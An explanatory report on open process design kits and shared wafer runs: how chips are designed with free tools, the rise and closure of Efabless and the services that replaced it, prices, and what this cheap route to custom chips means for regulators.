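# Open-source process design kits and shared wafer runs as cheap access to custom chips

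## What are an open process design kit and a shared wafer run?

An open process design kit and a shared wafer run let people outside the chip industry order chips of their own design. The kit contains the information a designer needs to draw a chip for a particular factory, and anyone may download it. The run splits the cost of manufacture among many customers. If a law required certain chips to carry a safety feature, regulators would have to consider whether someone could use the kit and the run to order a chip without it.

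### Foundries, wafers and masks

A chip is a small piece of silicon with transistors (electrical switches) on its surface and layers of metal wiring above them. Foundries are companies that manufacture chips to other people's designs. They make the chips on wafers, which are round slices of silicon usually 200 or 300 mm across. One wafer can hold hundreds or thousands of small chips, which a saw then cuts apart. Each separated chip is called a die.

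The foundry builds up a chip layer by layer, much like printing from a photographic negative. It shines light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The pattern in the coating determines where the foundry etches away, deposits or implants material. Each layer needs its own mask, so each design needs a mask set. Cohen and Lewicki (1981), in *MOSIS*, listed six masks for a simple process of the time, with a single layer of metal. The processes discussed here have up to seven metal layers and need many more masks. The mask set is the main fixed cost of a run, and a customer pays the same for it whether they want ten chips or ten million.

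A process node is the label of a manufacturing generation, such as 130 nm or 7 nm, and smaller numbers mean denser, faster circuits. The label is only a rough guide to dimensions. For example, the notes in Google and SkyWater's *SkyWater Open Source PDK* describe their "130 nm" process as a hybrid of 180 nm and 130 nm technology. They also date the first commercial use of 130 nm to 2001 or 2002. Processes of this age are still widely used. When Google (2022) announced an open kit for GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process, the foundry estimated world capacity for 180 nm applications at more than 16 million wafers a year. These wafers are used for motor controllers, radio tags, small microcontrollers and power management.

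### What a kit contains

The kit gives design software the description it needs of the factory's process. SkillSurf's *Introduction to the PDKs*, an online guide, lists the usual contents. Layer definitions give every layer of the drawing a name and a number. Design rules set limits on the shapes, such as how narrow a wire may be and how close it may run to the next one. Device models are equations that a simulator uses to predict how a transistor will behave, including the unusually fast and slow ones that any factory produces. Checking scripts automatically test the drawing against the design rules.

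Most kits also include standard cells, which are ready-drawn logic gates and storage elements that software assembles into larger circuits. Designers of digital chips rarely look inside them. The cells in a library share one height so that software can place them in rows. IHP, a German research institute with its own production line, supplies 84 of them with its 130 nm kit. Because that kit is open, outsiders can replace these cells with their own. Castañeda, Recchioni and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Standard-Cell Library for IHP 130 nm Developed by Students*, describe a course at ETH Zurich in which 19 students and their teachers drew a library of 220 cells, with wires 0.16 micrometres wide, the narrowest the process allows. On their most complex test circuit, which multiplies a matrix by a vector, the new cells took up 35% less area and used 39% less energy than IHP's at almost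 the same speed. Two chips with cells from earlier versions of the library have been manufactured and have passed initial tests, though one used only the 39 cells that the teachers had drawn to start the course.

Foundries normally hand over a kit only after the customer has signed a non-disclosure agreement. At the newest nodes, they do this to protect themselves from competitors, because the rules and models reveal a good deal about what a factory can do. Edwards gives another reason in *Google/SkyWater and the Promise of the Open PDK*. A few vendors dominate the design software market with their own file formats, and foundries prefer to support few formats because they have to do the work of supporting each one.

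Edwards argued in 2020 that keeping a process secret is no longer worthwhile once the process is old. He was a senior vice president of the shuttle operator Efabless, and so had a stake in the matter, but the argument is reasonable. Competitors could work out most of the information anyway, while the foundry keeps paying for agreements, customer tracking, download sites and support. Publication moves much of that work to the users. It also lets tool developers see the designs on which their tools fail. For example, early users of the first open kit found that Netgen, a free checking program, ran for hours. Edwards traced the fault and cut the run time to a few minutes by the next day.

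Signed agreements also give a foundry a list of everyone who can design for its process. An open kit requires no such agreement, so the foundry first learns who its designers are when they place an order.

### From code to die

The tutorial in IHP's *LibreLane* turns a very small design, an eight-bit counter, into a layout. The designer writes about a dozen lines in a hardware description language, which looks like programming but describes a circuit. At each tick of the clock, the counter goes back to zero if the reset signal is on, and otherwise adds one. A second file, four lines long, gives the counter's name, its source file, its clock input and the target speed of 100 million ticks a second. One command then starts LibreLane, a free program that runs other free programs in sequence. LibreLane grew out of OpenLane, a tool chain that Efabless released, and its developers describe the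 default sequence as ready for commercial tapeouts on SkyWater's process in FOSSi Foundation's *Announcing the Release of LibreLane* (2025).

LibreLane's *Built-in Flows and their Configuration Variables* describes that sequence. Verilator first checks the code for errors. Yosys then performs synthesis, translating the description into a netlist, which is a list of standard cells and the connections between them. The counter's netlist contains eight flip-flops, cells that each store one bit, and the gates that compute the next number.

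OpenROAD draws the outline of the block, places the cells, and builds a small tree of amplifying cells that carries the clock to all eight flip-flops at nearly the same moment. Then it routes the wires through the metal layers. It also checks whether every signal will arrive in time at high and low temperatures and voltages. Finally, two layout programs, Magic and KLayout, each write the result to a file in the GDSII format, and KLayout checks the two files for differences.

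The layout then goes through two standard checks, which LibreLane's *Newcomers’ Tutorial* explains. The design rule check compares the shapes in the layout with the foundry's rules, such as the minimum gap between two pieces of metal. Magic and KLayout both run it, because each catches errors that the other misses. For the comparison of layout against schematic, software extracts a netlist from the finished shapes, and Netgen compares it with the netlist that the design started from. This catches wires that touch but should not, wires that lead nowhere, and missing components. A further test checks for long wires that could collect charge during manufacture and damage a transistor. The counter passes all three checks.

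The design rule check establishes that the foundry can make the shapes, and the comparison establishes that the shapes match the designer's netlist. Neither check covers what the circuit is for. Netgen reports a component as missing only if the netlist includes it, so a chip whose designer had left out a legally required circuit from the start would pass both checks.

To turn the counter into a complete chip, LibreLane runs a longer sequence that adds a ring of contact pads for outside connections, a protective border and filler shapes. The designer then hands over the file, a step called tapeout. Herman (2025), in *Open-source process design kit based on IHP-SG13G2 technology*, cautions that the rule check in IHP's kit is only a pre-check and doesn't replace the foundry's own. The masks are then made, and the wafers are manufactured and sawn into dies. Herman gives a turnaround of about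 six months for IHP's plain digital process and eight for the full one. A typical order is 20 bare dies, and packaging is extra.

The free tools are good enough for real work at these nodes, though they are not the best available. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (2025) ran the same Yosys and OpenROAD chain on IHP's process for circuits meant for high-energy physics. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) comes from a team that builds much larger processors with commercial software, which it has found clearly outperforms the free tools. The team has still produced a complete 130 nm system on a chip using open tools throughout.

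### Sharing a mask set

The machine that prints a wafer exposes one rectangle at a time until it has covered the surface. That rectangle ordinarily contains copies of a single design, but on a shared run, or shuttle, it holds designs from many customers, and every exposure prints all of them. The customers therefore share one mask set and one batch of wafers. The early shuttles on SkyWater's process, which Google paid for, had 40 places each, according to Google's *Open source PDKs joining the Linux Foundation’s CHIPS Alliance* (2023). If the designers had been paying, each would have owed about a fortieth of the cost of the masks.

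In return, the customer accepts a fixed chip area, a limited number of chips and the operator's schedule. *Budget silicon manufacturing*, the shop page of the Singapore operator wafer.space, lists 1,000 dies per slot and, for the current run, a purchase deadline of 9 December 2026 and a layout file deadline of 16 December. Anyone who wants a million chips will eventually buy their own mask set.

A shuttle also puts an intermediary, the shuttle operator, between the designer and the foundry. The operator combines the separate layout files and sends the result to the foundry. Anyone who wants to check individual designs or customers can therefore do so at the operator or, later, at the foundry.

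Shared wafer runs became a regular service in January 1981, when the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute opened MOSIS with money from DARPA, the US defence research agency. MOSIS built on pooled runs by Carver Mead at Caltech and Lynn Conway's group at Xerox PARC. Researchers emailed their layouts and software packed them together, with Cohen and Lewicki reporting 65 projects on one set of wafers. DARPA's *MOSIS semiconductor service* gives a turnaround of four to ten weeks. MOSIS 2.0, the present-day successor, reports that the service processed more than 60,000 designs in the 1990s and 2000s.

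### The three main open kits

Before 2020, designers who had not signed a nondisclosure agreement had to use substitutes for a foundry's actual design kit. FreePDK and ASAP7, two kits widely used in universities, describe processes that no factory runs. MOSIS had public design rules that were used to make real chips. But according to Edwards, those rules were conservative enough to hide the foundries' actual limits, and the device models still required a nondisclosure agreement. SKY130 made a working foundry's exact rules and models public.

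| Kit | Foundry | Type of process | Metal layers | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKY130 | SkyWater, United States | 130 nm CMOS, mixed digital and analogue | 5, plus a local wiring layer | Mid-2020 |
| GF180MCU | GlobalFoundries | 180 nm CMOS for microcontrollers | 3 to 5 | August 2022 |
| SG13G2 | IHP, Germany | 130 nm BiCMOS | 7 | March 2023 (preview) |

CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips. BiCMOS adds bipolar transistors, which suit radio circuits because they work at very high frequencies, up to 350 GHz in IHP's version. GF180MCU has the largest features of the three and offers transistors for several voltages between 3.3 and 10 volts, which is useful for driving motors and managing power. SKY130 includes flash memory cells, which keep their contents without power. When SkyWater published the kit, its Minnesota factory had US Department of Defense accreditation as a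 trusted foundry.

Sources differ on when two of the kits were released. SKY130's own notes give May 2020, Hackaday's *Creating a Custom ASIC with the First Open Source PDK* (2020) reported on it in late June, and Edwards puts the launch in July. SG13G2's own notes give March 2023, but Vater (2023), in *SG13G2 OpenSource PDK*, places IHP's announcement about a year before a July 2023 talk.

All three kits come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the files, including commercially, but their publishers label them previews. Google and SkyWater's *Welcome to SkyWater SKY130 PDK’s documentation!* and Google and GlobalFoundries' *GlobalFoundries GF180MCU Open Source PDK* state in the same words that the files should work for test chips, without any guarantee, and are not for production. IHP's *130nm BiCMOS Open Source PDK* has a similar notice. The caution applies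 to the published files. The underlying processes have a long record, and customers with the confidential kits have used them to make many designs in volume.

Newer open kits support somewhat finer nodes. In October 2025 the ECOS Team (2025) announced one for a 55 nm process at ICsprout, a foundry that the Zhejiang provincial government and Zhejiang University founded in 2021. But 55 nm is still a mature node. Edwards expected foundries to keep guarding their newest processes closely, and five years later *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* listed the lack of open kits for advanced nodes among the main obstacles to more open designs.

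## How did free chip-making begin, and why did Efabless close?

On 30 June 2020, Tim Ansell of Google announced in an online talk that SkyWater's 130 nm kit was open and that Google would pay to manufacture designs made with it. The free runs mattered at least as much as the kit. In *Produce your own physical chips. For free. In the Open*, published the same day, Wagner (2020) wrote that money was the only remaining obstacle once the kit was public, because even a process more than a decade old would cost a designer at least a couple of thousand dollars. Efabless, a small Californian company, organised the runs for Google and built a business around them. It closed less than five years after the announcement, with several hundred of its customers' designs unfinished.

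### Google's free runs

SkyWater licensed its technology to Google, which published the kit and paid for the runs, according to SkyWater's chief technology officer, Kosier, in *SKY’s the Limit with the SKY130 Open-Source PDK*. Google also paid Efabless to collect the designs and send them to the foundry, as eeNews Analog's *Free chips courtesy of Google, SkyWater, eFabless* reported at the time. Designers paid nothing, since Google covered manufacture, packaging, test boards and shipping.

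The first call for designs closed on 30 November 2020. FOSSi Foundation's *45 Chips in 30 Days* (2021) gives 45 submissions for 40 places, while Kosier gives 42. The FOSSi paper also reports that 60% of the designs came from people who had never designed a chip. The designs included processor cores, a cryptocurrency miner, a processor for robots and an amateur satellite radio.

Submissions grew much faster than the number of places. Kosier counts 162 submissions in 2021 and 418 in 2022. In mid-2022, after six runs, Google reported that about 240 designs had been made out of just over 350 submitted. By November 2023, Google had paid for eight runs on SkyWater's process and a test run on GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process, and had made 360 designs out of more than 600 submitted. So between those dates, roughly 250 designs were submitted for about 120 places.

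The way of allotting places changed as the runs filled up. At the launch, SkyWater (2020) promised that designs left over from one run would move to the next. By the eighth run there was a lottery, with 147 entries for 40 places. For the runs on GlobalFoundries' process, Google (2022) gave designs that arrived early extra chances of selection. Among designs that met the entry conditions and passed the automatic checks, selection depended on timing and luck rather than merit or purpose.

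According to the programme's page, Efabless' *Make Your Own Chips for Free*, the main condition was that designers put the whole project in a public repository under an approved open-source licence. The project had to include the layout file and everything needed to regenerate it, so anyone could look at a design before the foundry made it. If a law had required these chips to include a particular circuit, its omission would have been visible in the published design, although nobody was responsible for checking.

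The free chips did not always work. Every design sat inside Caravel, a common frame from Efabless that held a small processor and the connections to the outside, so a mistake in the frame could affect every design on the run. When the first wafers came back, Efabless told designers that it had found problems with the control of the inputs and outputs. Munaut, one of the designers, expected the chips not to work at all but found that they could be made to work in part (*Bringing chips back from the dead*, 2022).

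The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, funded OpenROAD, the layout program central to Efabless's free tool chain, until 31 December 2023, according to UC San Diego. Google was reducing its support at about the same time. In November 2023 it opened one more run on GlobalFoundries' process, with entries due by 11 December, and referred designers to paid services after that.

### The paid service

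Efabless had been selling a paid service, chipIgnite, alongside the free runs. Prices started at $9,750, according to EEJournal. For that, a customer got ten square millimetres of silicon inside the same frame, the packaged chips and five assembled test boards. Efabless asked for a $200 deposit to reserve a place and the balance once the run was ready to go to the foundry, according to its *Program Overview*. Customers could use commercial design software. They could also keep their designs private, so the public could no longer see everything on the wafer.

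Because the cost of the masks is fixed, a service like this makes money only if the runs fill up. Efabless's April 2022 run had room for 40 projects and drew 13. At the starting price, those 13 would have brought in about $127,000, compared with $390,000 for a full run. In an October 2022 update on its *2204C chipIgnite Shuttle Service* (2022), Efabless told these customers that tests of chips from the second free run had exposed faults in the Caravel frame, so their chips had to be made again. It said it would resubmit the April and June projects with a corrected frame, pay for a faster run itself, and deliver in early 2023 instead of August 2022.

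Tiny Tapeout, an independent company founded by Matt Venn, was one of Efabless's most active customers. It divides one chip into small tiles and sells them separately, for as little as a hundred dollars a design. It lists 165 designs on its second run, 238 on its sixth and 369 on its ninth. This helped many more people design chips but did much less for Efabless's income, since all 369 designs on the ninth run reached Efabless through a single customer.

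Efabless's published totals should be read with similar care. Efabless (2024) claimed 1,400 designs and 600 tapeouts over three years, and 40 new commercial companies among its customers. The 600 tapeouts presumably include Google's free runs, in which case Google paid for more than half of them.

### The shutdown

Early in 2025, Efabless reported in its annual review, "A Year of Achievements and a Bright Future for Efabless", that 50 academic institutions were using its service and that customers had taped out 80 commercial designs since the company began. It closed less than a month later, and by 1 March 2025 people were discussing its notice in the forum thread *Shutdown Notice* (2025).

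The two claims are compatible with a company in trouble. Eighty designs at $9,750 each come to $780,000 over the company's whole life. University orders and any other work would add to the total, but it is still a small sum for a business that employed chip engineers and had, by its own count, developed thirteen chips in just over two years. The review also gave the number of designs in the company's community as "over 1400", the same count as the previous June.

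Efabless announced that it was stopping operations until further notice because of "funding challenges." Halfacree, in *Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble*, quotes the announcement and adds, citing unnamed sources, that a grant the company had been counting on did not arrive. Tiny Tapeout (2025) says instead that a funding round fell through unexpectedly. Both could have failed, or one account could be a loose retelling of the other. Nobody has publicly named the funder or the amount.

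Both versions imply that Efabless could not survive on its sales. This fits the thinly filled run of 2022, Tiny Tapeout's description of the old Efabless runs as subsidised, and the company's closure a little over a year after Google opened its last announced run. This is an inference, because Efabless never published accounts showing how much it lost on each run or how much Google paid it.

On 7 April 2025, Efabless made an assignment for the benefit of creditors, an alternative to bankruptcy under California law. It transferred all its assets to a new company affiliated with Sherwood Partners, which would sell them, pay its own costs and divide the rest among Efabless' creditors. Efabless' *Express interest* (2025), the notice of sale, set a 13 June deadline for offers.

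### What happened to the unfinished chips

Tiny Tapeout's seventh run reached its customers on 15 January 2025, weeks before Efabless shut down. The next three runs were at different stages.

| Tiny Tapeout run | Designs | Position when Efabless closed | What became of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 135 | Manufactured, waiting for packaging | Chips recovered and working by November 2025 |
| 9 | 369 | At SkyWater, early in manufacture | Unlikely ever to be finished |
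| 10 | No final count | Taking entries | Cancelled |

Run 8 survived because ChipFoundry, a company founded by former Efabless staff, bought the chips and had them packaged. By the end of September 2025, Tiny Tapeout had received 100 packaged chips and 100 bare dies. In November, Tiny Tapeout (2025) reported that the first tests showed working silicon, including a design that draws a fractal on a screen in real time.

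For runs 9 and 10, Tiny Tapeout had to start again with other manufacturers. It moved most of the digital designs from all three runs to a 130 nm process at IHP, a German institute, and submitted them in spring 2025. It could do this because software can turn the code for a digital design into a layout for a different factory. Analogue designers draw their circuits for one particular process, and the IHP run took only designs written in code. Tiny Tapeout (2026) announced in February that the IHP chips had been packaged.

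The German research ministry had paid for IHP's run on condition that nobody sold the chips, so Tiny Tapeout could only lend them, for up to two years, and only within the European Union and Switzerland. People elsewhere could get remote access to a chip in a laboratory. Tiny Tapeout also put nearly all of the designs, including the analogue ones, on an experimental SKY130 run organised by Cadence, a large vendor of design software. Cadence supplied only 40 bare dies per place, enough for testing but too few to send one to every designer.

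Tiny Tapeout's customers seem to have come out of the closure fairly well. The company said in *Efabless shuts down* that it was prepared to refund everyone whose chips it could not ship. It later gave affected customers coupons for a new run, and those who had prepaid for a development board on runs 9 or 10 could have one from a later run at no extra cost. Affected customers still lost a year or more. The money came largely from Tiny Tapeout and from the public bodies and companies that sponsored the replacement runs.

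The other chipIgnite customers had less protection. Efabless collected the balance before a run went to the foundry, so companies and universities on the September and November 2024 runs had probably paid in full. Anyone who did not get chips would have had to claim against the company's remaining assets, along with its other creditors. Efabless's notice of sale does not list how much it owed or to how many creditors.

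### The successors

Tiny Tapeout estimated that it would need about 50 times its volume at the time to get Efabless's price on SkyWater's process without Efabless. Jeff DiCorpo, who had answered for chipIgnite's delays in 2022, and Mohamed Kassem, a co-founder of Efabless, soon started a replacement, ChipFoundry, and offered a first SKY130 run for September 2025. That same month, ChipFoundry (2025) announced that it had bought Efabless's technology, including 15 patents.

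Tiny Tapeout told its customers that ChipFoundry, the new company, goes ahead with a run only if customers fill at least half of the slots. ChipFoundry decides two months before the deadline, and if too few slots are filled, the designs wait for the next run. Under this rule, Efabless would not have sent its April 2022 run to the foundry. Customers now risk a delay when a run is underfilled, instead of the company risking a loss as Efabless did.

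ChipFoundry's first two runs went ahead. Tiny Tapeout's chip on the September run held 237 designs (Tiny Tapeout, *And the best-looking chip goes to*, 2025), and its chip on the November run held 316, which covered 98% of the available area (Tiny Tapeout, 2025). ChipFoundry sponsored Tiny Tapeout's place on both runs, so the cheapest way to get a chip still depended partly on sponsorship.

Meanwhile Ansell, who had left Google, founded wafer.space to organise runs on GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process. According to Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space*, customers there get about ten times as many chips as on the SkyWater and IHP runs, mostly as bare dies. Tiny Tapeout's *2025 Year in Review* reports that it sent 12 chips to three factories that year, and calls the year a record. Efabless's closure, this channel's largest failure so far, interrupted hobbyists' and students' access to SkyWater's process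 for about six months and to IHP's for even less.

The quick recovery suggests that the channel depends on very few people. Ansell started Google's programme and then one of the two main replacements. DiCorpo and Kassem ran Efabless's service and then the other replacement. They already knew the foundries, tools and customers, and newcomers probably could not have done the same in half a year. It is convenient for a regulator to have only a handful of operators to talk to, but closing one would not close the channel for long if its staff were free to start another and a foundry was willing to take their orders.

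The kits themselves are less likely to disappear. In November 2023 Google planned to move both of its kits, after its last run, to a new working group at the CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware project of the Linux Foundation. It is unclear whether Google completed the handover. Because SKY130 has an open licence, it would remain available even if Google stopped maintaining its repositories, though someone else would have to maintain it. The kit would also be of limited use to people who want chips made if SkyWater stopped accepting shared runs.

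IonQ, a maker of quantum computers, announced in January 2026 that it would buy the foundry SkyWater for $1.8 billion, and it completed the purchase on 31 July, about two months early (Manufacturing Dive, 2026). SkyWater keeps its name and its chief executive, Thomas Sonderman, who said in the companies' press release that the foundry "remains fully committed to all of our semiconductor foundry customers" (The Quantum Insider, *IonQ Completes Acquisition of SkyWater Technology*, 2026).

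The US Federal Trade Commission cleared the deal on 28 July after considering whether IonQ might use the foundry against other customers. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2026) describes the worry that IonQ could restrict its rivals' access to the foundry or learn their secrets. Meador found too little evidence of harm to competition, partly because those rivals could go to other foundries. But his analysis concerned quantum computing companies and did not discuss shared runs at 130 nm. A small customer of ChipFoundry has Sonderman's general promise to rely on. If SkyWater dropped these runs, the customer would have to redo its design for another process, as Tiny Tapeout's customers did in 2025.

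## What can an individual order today, and at what price?

Most of the services that replaced Efabless are still taking designs in late 2026. The cheapest sells part of a chip for a few hundred dollars, and another sells a thousand dies of the customer's own design for $3,000 to $8,000.

### The open services

Tiny Tapeout is still the cheapest option, and it normally makes its customers' designs public. The price depends on the size of the design, the run, and whether the circuit is digital or analogue. Early-bird prices are only for individuals. For an IHP run in autumn 2025, Tiny Tapeout charged €50 a tile, €100 for a development kit (a board with the finished chip on it) and €25 for shipping, so a one-tile design cost €175 in all. That is probably the low end of the range. *Building wafer.space with Tim Ansell* (2025), a podcast episode from the same autumn, gives a typical price of around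 $300 a design. In November 2026, Tiny Tapeout was selling kits from its 2025 SkyWater runs for €300 each. Some people pay nothing, as Halfacree reports in *Matt Venn Announces Tiny Tapeout's Second Demoscene Contest*, where entrants got a free tile paid for by sponsors.

People who want a whole die can buy a slot from wafer.space, which offers four sizes on GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process. In *Custom Silicon at 7 Dollars* (Abhishek, 2025), founder Tim Ansell says customers with a crazy idea don't have to convince anyone of its worth: "You just have to find 7,000 dollars." For another $1,500, wafer.space wires the dies onto small circuit boards, so the customer doesn't have to find a packaging company. Customers may keep their designs private, though 29 projects from the first run have public repositories.

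ChipFoundry sells slots on SkyWater's 130 nm process. Tiny Tapeout submitted chips to three of its runs in 2026, and the last closed to Tiny Tapeout's customers on 30 November. ChipFoundry's current price is unclear. The best guide is Efabless's starting price from 2021, which bought 100 packaged chips, according to Business Wire.

Cadence has sold places on shared runs of SkyWater's process too. Cadence (2025) asked $10,000 to $12,000 for a place on its second run, depending on whether the customer wanted an extra type of memory, and accepted commercial and non-commercial designs from anywhere. On the first run, $10,000 bought 40 bare dies, according to SkyWater's *Lowering Barriers to Silicon*. The second run closed on 16 January 2026, and it is unclear whether Cadence has offered another. SkyWater also lists its own shared runs, but its calendar has no 130 nm date after April 2026.

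IHP charges by the square millimetre and charges much less if the customer publishes the design. Europractice, a European broker, lists IHP's 2026 price for a published design on the plain CMOS process as €1,500 per mm², falling to €1,000 once customers have together ordered more than 150 mm². An unpublished design on the same run costs €3,600 per mm² at the standard rate. With IHP's fast bipolar transistors, the prices are €2,800 for a published design and €5,840 for an unpublished one. A 2 mm² CMOS design would therefore cost at most €3,000 if published and €7,200 if not. For the open runs, IHP (2026) asks designers to name a licence and link to their repository. Customers get IHP's usual 20 dies, according to *Low Cost Open Source MPW Access with IHP 130nm BiCMOS OpenPDK* (Grabinski, 2025).

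IHP has also made chips free of charge, scheduling seven runs between May 2024 and September 2025 with a total of 670 mm² of silicon, for non-commercial designs only. It preferred designs under 2 mm², first-time entrants and circuits that nobody had submitted before (IHP, 2025). IHP had not yet worked out how to continue once the public funding ended.

| Service | Process | Area per design | Dies | Price | Time from deadline to delivery, as estimated | Must the customer publish? |
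|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Tapeout | 180 nm or 130 nm, depending on the run | One or more small tiles | One shared chip per kit | A few hundred dollars | 6 to 12 months | Designs are normally public |
| wafer.space | GlobalFoundries 180 nm | 4.9 to 20.12 mm² | 1,000 | $3,000 to $8,000 | 4 to 6 months | No |
| ChipFoundry | SkyWater 130 nm | About 10 mm² under Efabless | About 100 | Unclear; from $9,750 under Efabless | 6 to 9 months | Unclear; no under Efabless |
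| Cadence | SkyWater 130 nm | Up to 18.6 mm² | 40 | $10,000 to $12,000 | 6 months | Not among the listed conditions |
| IHP | IHP 130 nm | Any, priced by area | 20 | €1,000 to €2,800 per mm² | 6 to 8 months | Yes, at these prices |

### Brokers and foundries outside the open channel

Older brokers offer far more processes, mostly with confidential kits and at prices that suit institutions. Europractice offers processes down to TSMC's 7 nm. For GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process, it charges for at least 4 mm², which comes to €110,000 at the standard price, or about 9% less for customers who meet its conditions. Only universities and research institutes may buy a smaller block of 1 mm², for €36,300. CMP in Grenoble, and MOSIS and Muse Semiconductor in the United States, offer similar services, mainly to universities and companies. NW-AI Hub (2026), a US research consortium, accepts only American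 organisations for a 28 nm run at TSMC and forbids them to send the chips abroad.

In Asia, the main open route to a chip is GlobalFoundries' factory in Singapore, which makes wafer.space's chips. Fourteen beginners from a Japanese group, ISHI-KAI, put analogue circuits on the first run. Japan's own shared runs are conventional foundry services. Tower Semiconductor's *2026 MPW schedule* (2026) includes 65 nm runs at a factory in Uozu. Epson offers a prototype shuttle, but its *Silicon Foundry FAQ* says the service is generally for projects headed for mass production. China has the ECOS Team's open 55 nm kit, which is for a finer process than any in the table, but it is unclear whether a private customer can order chips designed with it.

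### What sharing saves

The table lists prices for wafer.space's third run, each for 1,000 dies. A ring of contact pads takes up the edge of each die, so the table also gives the cost of the area inside the standard ring.

| Slot | Die area | Area inside the standard pad ring | Standard price | Price per die | Price per mm² of die | Price per mm² inside the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20.12 mm² | 12.92 mm² | $8,000 | $8 | $0.40 | $0.62 |
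| Half width | 9.93 mm² | 4.46 mm² | $5,000 | $5 | $0.50 | $1.12 |
| Quarter | 4.9 mm² | 1.73 mm² | $3,000 | $3 | $0.61 | $1.73 |

The quarter slot has the lowest total price but the highest price per usable area. Each square millimetre inside its standard ring costs almost three times as much as in the full slot. Customers who draw their own ring, or do without one, can recover much of the area the standard ring takes up. They need the standard ring only if they want wafer.space to mount the dies on boards.

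Cadence's $10,000 slot is nearly as large as wafer.space's full slot and costs a quarter more. But it comes with 40 dies instead of 1,000, so each die costs $250 instead of $8. Extra dies are fairly cheap once somebody has paid for the masks, and wafer.space's low price per die comes mostly from supplying more of them.

A designer ordering a whole run alone at SkyWater would pay $200,000 to $300,000, according to the podcast. The podcast describes GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process as much cheaper but gives no figure, so SkyWater's price is best treated as an upper limit for a private run at GlobalFoundries. At that limit, the designer would pay 25 to 38 times the price of a full wafer.space slot.

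The same figure also helps explain what happened to Efabless. A SkyWater run split 40 ways costs $5,000 to $7,500 a slot, which left Efabless $2,250 to $4,750 of each starting price for packaging, test boards and staff. The 13 customers on its April 2022 run would have paid at least $70,000 less than the run cost. The figure also helps explain ChipFoundry's rule that half the slots must fill. If ChipFoundry charges about what Efabless did, 20 customers bring in just under $200,000, roughly the low estimate for a run.

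Masks get much more expensive at finer nodes. SemiAnalysis' *the dark side of the semiconductor* puts a mask set at hundreds of thousands of dollars between 90 and 45 nm, more than $1 million at 28 nm and more than $10 million at 7 nm. A $10 million mask set split among 40 customers would still cost each of them $250,000, excluding wafers.

### Use and delivery so far

Demand has grown since Efabless closed. Tiny Tapeout lists 1,233 designs on the runs that closed in 2025 and 1,964 on those that closed from January to November 2026. The real growth is probably larger, because the 2025 figure includes several hundred designs that Tiny Tapeout resubmitted after the closure. But these figures count designs, many of which come from classes. Tiny Tapeout taught 500 people in eight workshops in 2025, and it has set aside three of its four chips on wafer.space's third run for workshops.

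Delivery is slow and often late. Customers on Tiny Tapeout's second run waited almost 14 months after the December 2022 deadline. The wait fell to seven and a half months by the seventh run, but the closure pushed it to nearly 15 for the eighth. The two SkyWater runs of autumn 2025 had estimated shipping dates in July and August 2026, nine to ten months after their deadlines. Tiny Tapeout's shop now lists a kit for the ninth run, whose wafers the company had more or less given up on. Those chips may come from a copy of the run that the company later put on Cadence's shuttle.

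The first wafer.space run closed to designs on 3 December 2025, and wafer.space planned to ship the dies on 15 March (wafer.space, 2025). It had the diced wafers by 19 April (wafer.space, 2026), and Ansell (2026) reported on 7 May in *GF180MCU Run 2 is Here!* that some customers' dies had shipped. So the first deliveries took about five months instead of the planned three and a half. GlobalFoundries took 12 weeks of that time (Ansell, 2026, *Run 1 Wafers Have arrived*). Every customer should have had first samples by the end of May, but not necessarily a thousand dies.

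Sales are growing from a small base. The first run raised $55,500 on the crowdfunding site Crowd Supply, less than the price of eight slots. Yet wafer.space reports that it filled every slot, so some customers must have paid another way or received their slots for free. The second run had raised $167,500 shortly before sales closed in June 2026, or about 22 full slots at the standard price of $7,500 (wafer.space, 2026). That is still less than the low estimate for a run at SkyWater, so either GlobalFoundries' process is much cheaper or wafer.space has other income. Ansell told Abhishek that wafer.space takes no outside investment and cannot continue unless enough people buy slots.

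### From a shuttle to volume production

Chips from an ordinary shuttle are usually for testing only. Ansell told Abhishek that foundries tend to run shuttles at a loss to attract customers, and that their agreements generally don't let customers sell the chips. Customers of wafer.space can sell theirs. Ansell suggests using the first hundred chips for a prototype that won't work, the next hundred for one that does, and around 500 for a first small product.

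A customer who needs more can buy another slot on the next run, again at $8 a die. Efabless offered a similar option in 2021, at $20 each for 1,000 chips. For larger volumes, the customer moves to a private mask set. Fraunhofer IIS's *Foundry Services* lists the usual steps: up to 50 samples from a shuttle, then 100 to 1,000 chips from extra shuttle wafers, then a private mask set with about six wafers, then lots of 25 wafers. On the 180 nm process, GF180MCU PDK's *Manufacturing* directs customers who are moving towards production to GlobalFoundries' own shuttle programme. Because the kit is the same, they do not have to redraw the circuit for another factory.

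When does a private mask set pay? Tekmos' *accessing newer technologies* works through an example with a $500,000 mask set and 300 mm wafers at $4,000 each. A die of 25 mm² takes up a sixteenth of the mask area, so its owner's share of the masks is about $32,000. But only a sixteenth of each wafer is theirs too. They get 165 dies per wafer, at about $24 each, where a private run would give them 16 times as many at about $1.50. The costs are equal when

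32,000 + 24n = 500,000 + 1.5n,

which gives n of about 20,800 chips. Tekmos sells chips of this kind and chose the numbers, but the method is sound.

An estimate for wafer.space gives a similar threshold. At $8 a die, a customer would have to buy 25,000 dies to spend $200,000, the low figure for a whole run at SkyWater. If a private run on GlobalFoundries' process costs half as much, the threshold falls to about 12,500. A 200 mm wafer holds roughly 1,400 full-slot dies, so a single lot of 25 wafers would yield about 35,000, more than either threshold. Customers therefore save money by staying on shared runs, with an operator still handling their layouts, until they need roughly 10,000 to 30,000 chips. Above that, they have good reason to deal with the foundry directly.

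A foundry may not be very interested in a small company's order. Fraunhofer IIS says its own average project needs about 50,000 chips, while 25 large wafers are enough for 250,000 chips of 7 mm². A broker can therefore remain useful to a small company long after the company has moved on from shared wafer runs.

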